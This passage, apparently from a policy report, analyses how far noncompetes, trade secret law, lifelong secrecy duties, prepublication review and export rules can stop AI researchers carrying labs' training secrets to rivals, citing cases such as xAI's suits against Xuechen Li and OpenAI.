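Vetting does little about researchers who change jobs openly, so a lab might prefer to keep them away from rivals until their knowledge is out of date. The usual tool is a noncompete agreement, which bars an employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving. But OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, as are many of their competitors' researchers, and such agreements are almost always void there. A researcher in California can generally leave one lab and immediately join another, although the first lab's trade secrets remain protected.

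### Noncompete agreements

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872, as Perry and Howell note in *A Tale of Two Statutes*. Most other states enforce noncompetes that are reasonable in length and area, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*.

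Federal courts in California used to allow narrow restraints that left most of a person's profession open. The state's Supreme Court rejected that exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had agreed not to do similar work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving. He could have worked for anyone else, but the court still held the restriction void. It declined to decide whether a restraint might be valid if an employer needed it to protect trade secrets, and employers have argued about that since.

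Two further laws took effect on January 1, 2024. One of them, Assembly Bill 1076, wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600, as At the Lectern's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023) explains. A court must therefore void an employee's noncompete, however narrow it is. The bill also made it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, according to a guide by Vaquill AI (2026).

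Senate Bill 699 goes further by forbidding employers to enforce a void noncompete regardless of where and when the employee signed it, even if the employee worked outside California at the time. Employees can sue for damages and legal fees. On paper, a researcher who signed a noncompete in Boston could escape it by joining a lab in San Francisco.

Courts in other states don't have to follow California law. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Massachusetts betting company DraftKings, moved to Los Angeles in 2024 to work for its competitor Fanatics. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law, as his contract specified, and upheld an order enforcing his one-year noncompete across the United States. The researcher from Boston would therefore run a real risk of being held to a noncompete, especially if the old employer sued in its home state first.

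California's exceptions to its ban on noncompetes cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership or limited liability company. A founder who sells a startup to a lab can validly promise not to compete with it. Many researchers own shares in their employer, but that may not be enough to bring them under the exception for sales. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California appeals court refused to enforce a noncompete against a doctor whose employer had made him buy a small stake that he had to sell back on leaving, because it considered the share sale a sham.

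Employers can also forbid current employees to work for a competitor. That gives a lab good grounds to ask about outside work, but an employee who has found a better job can usually resign at once.

### Inevitable disclosure

A lab without a noncompete might ask a judge to block a researcher's move to a rival by arguing that the researcher couldn't do the new job without using the lab's secrets. This argument is called the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), decided by a federal appeals court under Illinois law. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. He left to run Gatorade and Snapple for a competitor, Quaker Oats. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo but no noncompete.

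The court upheld an order that kept Redmond out of his new job for about five months. It thought he would inevitably rely on what he knew about PepsiCo's plans when he made decisions for Quaker, even if he meant to keep his promise. The judges also doubted his honesty, because he had misled PepsiCo about the job offer. Without those doubts, the order might have been harder to justify.

The argument applies easily to AI research, because someone who has spent two years finding out which training settings work can't ignore that knowledge when choosing settings for a new employer. If California accepted the doctrine, a lab could plausibly use it against almost any senior researcher.

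California's courts don't accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court refused to let a lock company stop its former sales executive from working for a competitor, Kwikset. The court reasoned that the doctrine would give the employer a noncompete that the employee had never agreed to and that section 16600 would have voided anyway.

A company can't avoid this by suing under federal law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets, but a judge may not use it to prevent someone from taking a job. A judge may set conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. The order also must not conflict with a state law like section 16600.

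### General skill and trade secrets

A worker may take general knowledge, skill and experience to a new job, including skill gained at the old employer's expense. A trade secret stays protected even if the worker carries it only in memory. Washington's trade secret statute is based on the same model law as California's, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a memorized client list gets the same protection as a written one.

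The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes. A researcher who has learned to notice when a training run is about to fail can use that skill anywhere, but one who reveals a particular model's unpublished learning-rate schedule is probably disclosing a trade secret. Most useful knowledge falls somewhere in between. A lab that sues in a California state court must identify its alleged secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence about it, and it is likely to lose if it can describe the secret only as "everything she knows about training."

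Failed experiments are especially hard to classify. Suppose a lab spends $20 million testing a new way to train very large models and finds that training becomes unstable above a certain size. A researcher who worked on the test joins a competitor, where a colleague proposes the same experiment.

The test result could qualify as a trade secret. The drafters of the model law wrote that lengthy and expensive research showing that a process won't work could be very valuable to a competitor. The lab would still have to show that it kept the result secret and that the field didn't already know it. If another company had published the same failure, the researcher could discuss it freely. DeepSeek, for example, has published two of its own failures.

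If the result is still secret, what the researcher may do depends on how they respond:

- They could describe the earlier test, with the cost and the size at which training failed. This is probably unlawful disclosure.
- They could say that they doubt the method will work at scale and give reasons any expert might give. This looks like general skill, although the real reason for their confidence may be the secret result.
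- They could say nothing and work on something else. The old lab might call this using the secret, but it would have almost no way to prove it.

Charles Tait Graves, a trade secrets lawyer, argued in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007) that protecting knowledge of what doesn't work makes little sense for departing employees, because obeying the law would mean repeating known mistakes. His argument is strongest for a researcher who tells the new employer nothing, and weaker for one who hands over a table of results, since nobody needs to do that to avoid repeating an experiment.

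Even when a competitor uses a secret, the former employer may struggle to prove it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses how hard it is to prove what went into a rival's AI system. There is even less evidence when the rival uses the secret to avoid running an experiment.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have tested where California's courts draw this line. The first was against Xuechen Li, one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, who helped train its chatbot Grok and had access to components across its technology stack. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, unlawful computer access and fraud.

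According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of company stock in the summer of 2025. On July 25, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal system, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in writing and in person, with his lawyer present.

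Vetting doesn't seem to have helped. xAI told the court that it ran background checks on employees and contractors with access to its data. Li had a new doctorate from Stanford and millions of dollars, so a search for debts would have found little to worry about. xAI had arranged his second stock sale partly to keep him, but the sale might have been a better warning. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling equity, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. But many loyal employees also sell stock.

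Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to give up his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, Li could not take any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with their staff.

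That was a severe restriction on a researcher in California, but it differed from inevitable disclosure because xAI had presented evidence that Li had copied files. It was also due to expire on October 7 unless the judge extended it. The ban on working depended on deletion, which examiners can verify for a laptop but not for a person's memory. Li would still have had to keep the secrets he remembered confidential, but the order offered no practical way to check that he did.

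Li invoked his right against self-incrimination in response to some of the demands. There appear to be no reports of a trial or final judgment in the case. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to bring secrets. The suit concerned eight former employees, two of whom had allegedly taken source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI didn't say whether the recruiter had told them to take it. OpenAI replied that one of the engineers had deleted the code before joining, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back*.

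Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI amend it. The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 she dismissed that too and barred xAI from amending it again. xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that his presentation disclosed any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

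The judge saw questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that she also found the complaint described, at most, OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal act.

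The ruling concerns xAI's allegations, and no court has examined what OpenAI learned from these people. The ruling doesn't allow a lab to ask candidates for secrets or to use secrets it knows were stolen. But it makes suing the new employer much harder when the only evidence is that people moved and talked about their work, which is probably how most remembered secrets would reach a competitor.

The ruling may not be final, because xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. To recover them, OpenAI would have to show that xAI sued in bad faith, and it argues that xAI sued to discourage its own staff from joining a rival.

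### Newer lawsuits

Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). The largest recent dispute concerns hardware. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, over secrets that OpenAI allegedly wanted for its planned consumer devices. Apple says that Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations of theft.

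Apple (2026) alleges that Liu told a job candidate which confidential material about unannounced Apple products to study before her interview. A candidate who did this could remember the material and bring no files. The alleged instruction would make the interview very different from an ordinary conversation about past work, but Apple could learn of it only if somebody kept the messages or talked.

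Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and the company was using them. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple.

OpenAI filed counterclaims on November 27. It accuses Apple of gaining secrets by rehiring someone who had worked at OpenAI for six months and may have joined to steal documents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information and says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The main claims on both sides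 are undecided.

In April 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against a company that labels data for AI developers. The company had interviewed and then hired an employee of a rival data-labeling company, and the order forbids it to use, disclose or destroy confidential information it allegedly got in doing so, according to *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026). So a company can still win an order against a competitor that hires its staff, although xAI failed to.

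### Places that allow restraints

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no broader than reasonably necessary. Employers there also use garden leave, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but does no work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind barred some staff who worked on its Gemini models from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while paying them. DeepMind said it used noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said people at the company regularly contacted him in despair about their noncompetes.

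The rules in other American states vary a good deal.

| Place | Can an employer keep a researcher from a rival? | Longest period | Pay during the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, apart from the business-sale and partnership exceptions | None for ordinary employees | Not applicable |
| Massachusetts | Yes, if the terms are reasonable | Usually one year | At least half of salary, or another agreed benefit |
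| Florida | Yes, with a strong presumption for highly paid staff under a 2025 law | Four years | Salary during garden leave; none required under a noncompete |
| England | Yes, if the terms are reasonable | No fixed limit | Normal pay during garden leave; usually none under a noncompete |

Garden leave gives the secrets a researcher remembers time to lose value, which vetting cannot do. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance still halved about every eight months, the field would need only about 35% as much after a year. By then, a recipe that halved training costs when its inventor left would no longer put a rival ahead of everyone else, although it might still help if the rival could combine it with newer methods. A secret that would stay useful for several years would keep much more of its value.

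The leave also doesn't prevent a researcher from meeting friends at other labs. If a company shares a secret between its London and San Francisco offices, its California contracts limit how well it can protect that secret.

The federal government nearly ended most of these differences. The Federal Trade Commission voted 3 to 2 in April 2024 to ban nearly all employee noncompetes, which it estimated bound about 30 million Americans. A federal judge in Texas, Ada Brown, struck the rule down that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect, finding that the commission had no power to issue it. In September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal and said it would challenge noncompetes case by case, so state law still decides most disputes.

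### Evidence on mobility and innovation

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that section 16600 helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in California could carry know-how from firm to firm, so each firm lost some secrets but gained from those of other firms. He argued from history and legal rules, and the two regions also differed in industries and business culture.

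In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the claim about mobility by following college-educated men in the computer industry through monthly census surveys from 1994 to 2001. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employers in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers at similar rates, which suggests that state law contributed. But people in other industries changed jobs no more often in California than elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

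Michigan provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1985 its legislature repealed a set of old competition statutes and, apparently by accident, removed the state's ban on noncompetes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. Relative to the others, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers after the repeal. The effect was larger for inventors who, like many frontier researchers, had narrow specialties or skills tied to one firm.

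Patents show a move only when someone patents at both jobs, so the study probably missed many. It also measured movement, not innovation.

The best direct evidence on how noncompetes affect innovation comes from Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023), who compared states as their noncompete rules changed. They found that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Patents are an awkward measure of innovation at AI labs, which keep many of their best methods secret.

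### What a job move does to vetting

A lab's decision to trust a researcher applies only to that lab. When the researcher leaves, the lab can no longer monitor their work, require them to report foreign contacts or move them away from sensitive projects. Their new employer may have stricter checks, weaker ones or none. It will design any checks to protect its own secrets, and it has little reason to care whether the researcher keeps their old lab's.

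The number of people outside the first lab's program can grow quickly. Suppose the lab vets 100 researchers who know a recipe, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. After three years, about 39 of them work elsewhere. Even if the lab vetted them well, it assessed them when they had a different employer and faced different pressures.

The new employer has a legal reason to keep out stolen files. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to have new hires certify that they don't possess a former employer's confidential information. This works reasonably well for documents. But a researcher can't hand back a recipe they remember, so the former employer has to rely on the researcher's continuing duty to keep it secret.

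## Can secrecy duties last after a researcher leaves?

Researchers who leave a lab still remember its secrets after they lose their passwords and any security clearance. A duty to keep those secrets works only if they take the promise seriously or fear that someone will find out they broke it. The US government has placed lifelong secrecy duties on millions of people and has defended them in court since the 1970s, so its record gives some idea of what a lab could gain by imposing similar duties.

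### Promises for life

People with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, in which they promise never to divulge classified information to anyone without first checking that the recipient is authorized to receive it. The form applied to nearly five million people in 2013, according to *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists.

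A stricter form, 4414, covers sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods and is limited to people on formal access lists. People who sign it must also let the government check any writing, even a novel, that might draw on this information. Both forms apply during employment "and at all times thereafter", as a federal appeals court noted in *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021).

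Algorithmic secrets usually stop mattering before the duty to keep them ends. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, generally requires officials to choose a release date no more than 25 years ahead, and forbids keeping anything classified indefinitely. Most algorithmic secrets are likely to matter for far less than 25 years.

### How prepublication review works

Many former officials must also submit their writing to a government censor before publishing it, a duty known as prepublication review. The process has five steps:

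1. The author decides whether the rules cover the work. The CIA asks for anything that mentions the agency, or that deals with intelligence on a subject where the author had access to secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) asks for material only when the author can't be sure that it is unclassified and approved for release.
2. The author submits the text before showing it to outsiders. DIA's *PrePublication Review*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance, requires this before disclosure to any unauthorized person, which would normally include a publisher's editor.
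3. Reviewers look for classified or otherwise protected information, and may send the text to other agencies whose secrets it might contain. The NSA aims to finish in 25 days and the CIA in 30. The Defense Department wants to see articles ten working days before publication and books 30 working days before.
4. The agency clears the text or demands cuts.
5. An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

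Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel, because authors must submit a broad range of material so that reviewers can find the small part that is secret. The breadth makes sense if authors can't always recognize what is sensitive, a difficulty that former AI researchers often share.

### Three court cases

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after nearly 14 years, published a novel about a fictional spy agency and planned a nonfiction book. The government sued to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (Haynsworth 1972), a federal appeals court upheld that duty but limited it. The CIA could block only information that was classified and not already public, and it had to respond within 30 days. Marchetti could ask a judge to check whether information met those two conditions, but not whether the CIA had been right to classify it. The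 court also refused to enforce the broader oath he had signed on leaving where it covered unclassified information.

The judges didn't treat rumor as publication, because an insider who confirms a rumor tells people something new. In AI, for example, competitors could only guess whether George Hotz was right when he described GPT-4's supposed design on a podcast. An OpenAI engineer who confirmed his description would have given them valuable information without adding any technical detail.

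The Supreme Court gave the government a strong remedy in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without first submitting it to the CIA, after leading officials to believe he would. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Court still awarded the government all of Snepp's profits from the book, including about $60,000 in advances, because he had broken his promise to let the CIA review it before publication.

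The majority reasoned that nobody could measure the harm from such a book, that token damages would deter no one, and that a trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute, contract or common-law rule authorized the government to take the profits.

Taking the profits is an effective penalty for an author, whose book earns royalties. It would work poorly against a researcher who gives a new colleague a useful hint, because a court would struggle to determine how much of the researcher's salary was due to the hint.

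The third case, *Edgar v. Haines*, challenged the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Five former employees argued that the rules were vague, gave censors too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. Niemeyer ruled that the systems were a reasonable way to protect national security, and that the five had accepted review when they signed their agreements. He left open whether some of their reviews had taken too long, because a few slow cases would not make the system unconstitutional. In May 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

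### How review fails in practice

Delay is the most common complaint about prepublication review. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, said that the agency usually reviewed his books in under two months but took 11 months to review *Whistleblower at the CIA*. In March 2022, the Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* reported that the CIA expected to take more than a year to review a book.

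Reviewers also demand cuts that they later abandon. Richard Immerman, a former ODNI official, appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80% of what the agencies had removed. The government first ordered 339 deletions from Marchetti's nonfiction book and later reduced them to 168, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The Knight Institute, which is not a neutral observer because it helped bring the *Edgar* case, found that agencies have also censored facts that authors learned from newspapers, congressional hearings and even the agencies' own websites.

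The House Intelligence Committee worried that slow and burdensome prepublication reviews were leading some people to opt out of the process, according to FAS's *Pre-Publication Review Must Be Timely & Fair, Says HPSCI*. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer and a plaintiff in *Edgar*, published a memoir without submitting it for review. Just Security, citing one of its own authors, reported that other people never take government jobs because they don't want their writing reviewed for life.

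Reviews have also been inconsistent, because agencies had different rules and gave former staff different answers about what to submit. In July 2024 the director of national intelligence issued a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 711. It covers unofficial material that a "fully-informed person" with access to the relevant intelligence might reasonably think contains secrets or derives from them. Agencies then asked who counts as fully informed, so the director's office (ODNI) issued its *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025). There appear to be no published figures on whether the directive has made reviews faster or fairer.

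A lab could probably review a former researcher's paper faster than the CIA reviews a memoir, because the paper is shorter and the lab has fewer secrets to check it against. But the lab would face a similar temptation to cut criticism along with secrets. The Knight Institute points out that review can't stop deliberate leaks, because people who leak on purpose don't submit their manuscripts. Review also can't catch secrets revealed in conversation, because there is no text to submit beforehand.

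### Could the government classify a lab's methods?

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A training recipe that a lab invents with its own staff and money normally meets none of these conditions, and vetting the researchers wouldn't change that. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance would owe the government lifelong silence about classified intelligence briefings but not about the lab's recipe.

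The order could cover future methods if the government paid a lab to develop them under a classified contract. Courts have long enforced secrecy terms in defense contracts. Haynsworth cites a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court sided with the government against a company that wanted to reveal a torpedo's details to other buyers. That company had agreed to build weapons for the Navy, though, and such a contract would not cover methods a lab had already developed on its own.

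Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who makes the discovery, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would be producing secret information from the start. People call such data "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department used the Act to classify parts of SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately.

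The main court test of this power against the press ended without a clear answer. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

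Congress would have to pass a new law to create restricted data for AI, and defining the category would be difficult. Lawmakers wrote the nuclear definition in the 1940s, when the government controlled nearly all the relevant work. Private companies in several countries now develop AI methods, many of which are already public. A definition broad enough to cover the next valuable training recipe might also cover ideas that a graduate student could discover independently and publish abroad.

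The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private discoveries, but only if the inventor seeks a patent. If a defense agency concludes that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last a year and can be renewed, and breaking one can bring two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. The government withdrew the order after protests.

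This shows that the act can cover mathematical methods. But a lab that relies on trade secrecy has no reason to describe its best methods in a patent application, so the act would probably not cover the most valuable secrets.

| Source of the duty | What it covers | How long it lasts | Could it cover a recipe a lab invented itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance agreement | Classified information | For life, unless officials release the information | Not normally |
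| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Until the government declassifies the data | No; Congress would need to pass a similar law for AI |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | One year at a time, renewable | Only if the lab applied for a patent |
| Private confidentiality contract | The employer's confidential information | Often indefinitely | Yes |

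### The First Amendment objections

A law that made private AI research secret would face serious constitutional objections. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court held that the government bears a heavy burden in justifying a prior restraint, which is an order that blocks speech in advance. It ruled that the government had not met that burden, even though the documents were classified.

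The government won against Marchetti and Snepp largely because both men had accepted positions of trust and signed secrecy agreements. Haynsworth wrote that the First Amendment bars the government from using such agreements to restrict unclassified or officially disclosed information. A researcher at a private lab has made no comparable promise to the government. Congress could require one as a condition of working on frontier models, but the researcher could object that signing isn't a free choice if every leading lab has to require it.

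The strongest precedent for the government is the Wisconsin judge's order against *The Progressive*, which applied to a writer who had never held a clearance. But the judge was worried about the spread of hydrogen bombs, and most training recipes only make a model cheaper or better. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a method that made it much easier to build a model that can design biological weapons. Even then, a court might hesitate if scientists elsewhere were free to publish the same idea.

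### What a private contract can do

A lab can impose a lasting duty without classification. Employees normally sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave, often with no end date. Trade secret law creates a similar duty that lasts as long as the information stays secret. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to enforcing these duties. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a judge can forbid someone to disclose a trade secret without violating their right to free speech. An appeals court later lifted the order because the secret, a method for unlocking DVDs, had already spread widely online.

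If a former employee breaks the duty or threatens to, a court can order them not to use or disclose the secret. It can also award the lab damages based on its losses or the other side's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the misconduct was willful and malicious. The order normally ends once the information is public, although a judge may extend it long enough to remove any unfair head start.

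California law limits how much a lab can call confidential. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court refused to enforce a quantitative trading firm's confidentiality terms against Richard Brown, a former employee. The court found that the terms defined confidential information so broadly that they would have kept him out of his field permanently, which gave them the same effect as a noncompete. Aschenbrenner uses trading firms as his example of companies that keep compact secrets, but labs that copy those firms' contracts risk a similar ruling.

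A lab could avoid that problem by naming its secrets precisely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment at their third security level. A researcher who signed one could hardly claim later that they didn't know the recipe was secret. The lab might also set an end date for each compartment, so that former staff would have a short list of current secrets to remember instead of a vague duty covering everything they had learned.

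A lab could also ask former researchers to submit papers for review, but it couldn't rely on *Snepp* to justify a broad review requirement. The Supreme Court said in that case that private law on competition had no bearing on a contract with the CIA. A lab's contract is private, and section 16600 applies to it.

### Whistleblowers and OpenAI's exit terms

A confidentiality contract can't lawfully silence a researcher completely. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a sealed court filing. An employer whose contracts don't give notice of this immunity can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

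California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has also protected some reports of danger when no law has been broken. A frontier lab may not use a contract to stop staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

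These exceptions do little to weaken the protection of algorithmic secrets. A researcher can show the attorney general a dangerous training method but still can't post it online or describe it to a competitor. The exceptions don't cover researchers who want to warn the public directly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs to allow public criticism about risks as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets.

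They were writing a few weeks after a dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the threat to former staff's equity and released them from the promise unless it was mutual, but they still had a duty to protect confidential information.

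OpenAI's threat, like the penalty in *Snepp*, put money at risk without requiring proof of how much harm a person had done. Equity would give a lab far more leverage over a researcher than book royalties gave the CIA over Snepp. But OpenAI's terms mainly restricted criticism, and OpenAI dropped them within days of their becoming public. A lab that made equity depend on keeping a narrow list of technical secrets might meet less resistance, although it would still have to find out when someone had revealed one.

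### "Try it this way"

Suppose a researcher moves to a new lab and helps a colleague whose training run keeps failing. The researcher looks at the settings and suggests a change, and the run recovers. The change comes from a secret recipe at the old lab, but the researcher doesn't mention that and may not even be thinking about it.

The colleague has no reason to suspect anything, because experienced people are expected to know such things. The new lab has records of the changed setting but little incentive to ask where the idea came from. The old lab would want to know, but it can't see those records, and a training trick often leaves no visible trace in the finished model. It would most likely find out from someone at the new lab who changes jobs or falls out with the researcher, and then talks.

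Even if the old lab learns that its rival now uses the method, it would still have to show that the idea came from the researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance beforehand that the researcher would share the method. If the researcher shared it, the rival had a 90% chance of adopting it within six months. If not, the rival had a 30% chance of arriving at it independently. The rival's adoption of the method then raises the chance that the researcher shared it from 20% to 43%. That is short of the civil standard, which requires the claim to be more likely than not, and far short of the proof needed for a criminal conviction.

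The evidence would be stronger if the method were unusual. If the rival had only a 5% chance of finding it independently, the probability that the researcher talked would rise to 82%. The researcher's former lab might have a reasonable case if the rival started using the same strange combination of a dozen settings, but a much weaker one if the rival had only lowered a learning rate. To compare the methods, the lab would usually need the rival's internal records. To get those, it would have to file a complaint specific enough to survive dismissal, which xAI failed to do against OpenAI.

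Even a witness to the conversation might not settle the matter, because the researcher could say the suggestion came from general skill. A signed compartment agreement would help show that the researcher knew the recipe, but not that the suggestion came from it.

### What a lasting duty can still deter

Supporters of lasting duties can reply that the duties are worth having even if they don't stop every remark. They work much better against publication than against private remarks, because a paper or blog post has a named author and a date, and the old lab can read it. Publication also gives a secret to every competitor at once, so preventing a single post may protect more value than preventing several private conversations.

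This benefit is smaller than it looks for researchers who join another secretive lab. Their new employer would want to keep a stolen advantage to itself, and would probably stop them from publishing it even if they had promised their previous employer nothing. The duty matters more for researchers who move to a university, or to a company that publishes its methods and releases its models openly.

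A lasting duty can also discourage foreign companies from recruiting openly for secrets. The old lab can often see that a former researcher has taken a job abroad, and can tell the new employer which duties still apply. If the employer then uses a secret, it can't easily claim it didn't know. Motorola won damages of several hundred million dollars from Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired some of its engineers in Malaysia and used its trade secrets. But the engineers had taken thousands of documents, so the case is weak evidence that Motorola could have won if the engineers had relied on memory.

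Collecting from a foreign company is hard if it has little property or business in the United States, and a researcher who has moved abroad permanently may also be out of reach. The duty has more force over someone who still has American shares, family in the country or plans to return.

Since 2022, federal law has restricted former intelligence staff who held certain sensitive posts from working for foreign governments, in many cases for 30 months after they leave. This rule is easier to enforce than a secrecy duty, because officials can check whether someone has taken a job much more easily than they can find out what that person has said. California would not let a lab write a similar ban into its own contracts, so the restriction would have to come from the federal government.

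## Can export licensing decide which foreign researchers learn the secrets?

Secrecy duties begin once someone knows a secret, but export law can apply earlier. An American company sometimes needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it explains a technology to a foreign employee. BIS doesn't appear to require licenses for AI training methods at present, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same regulations to cut off foreigners' access to two frontier models.

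### When a conversation counts as an export

When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, a release can be a spoken or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology. An engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague in conversation may therefore have exported it. The rule suits algorithmic secrets because it covers disclosures made without copying a file.

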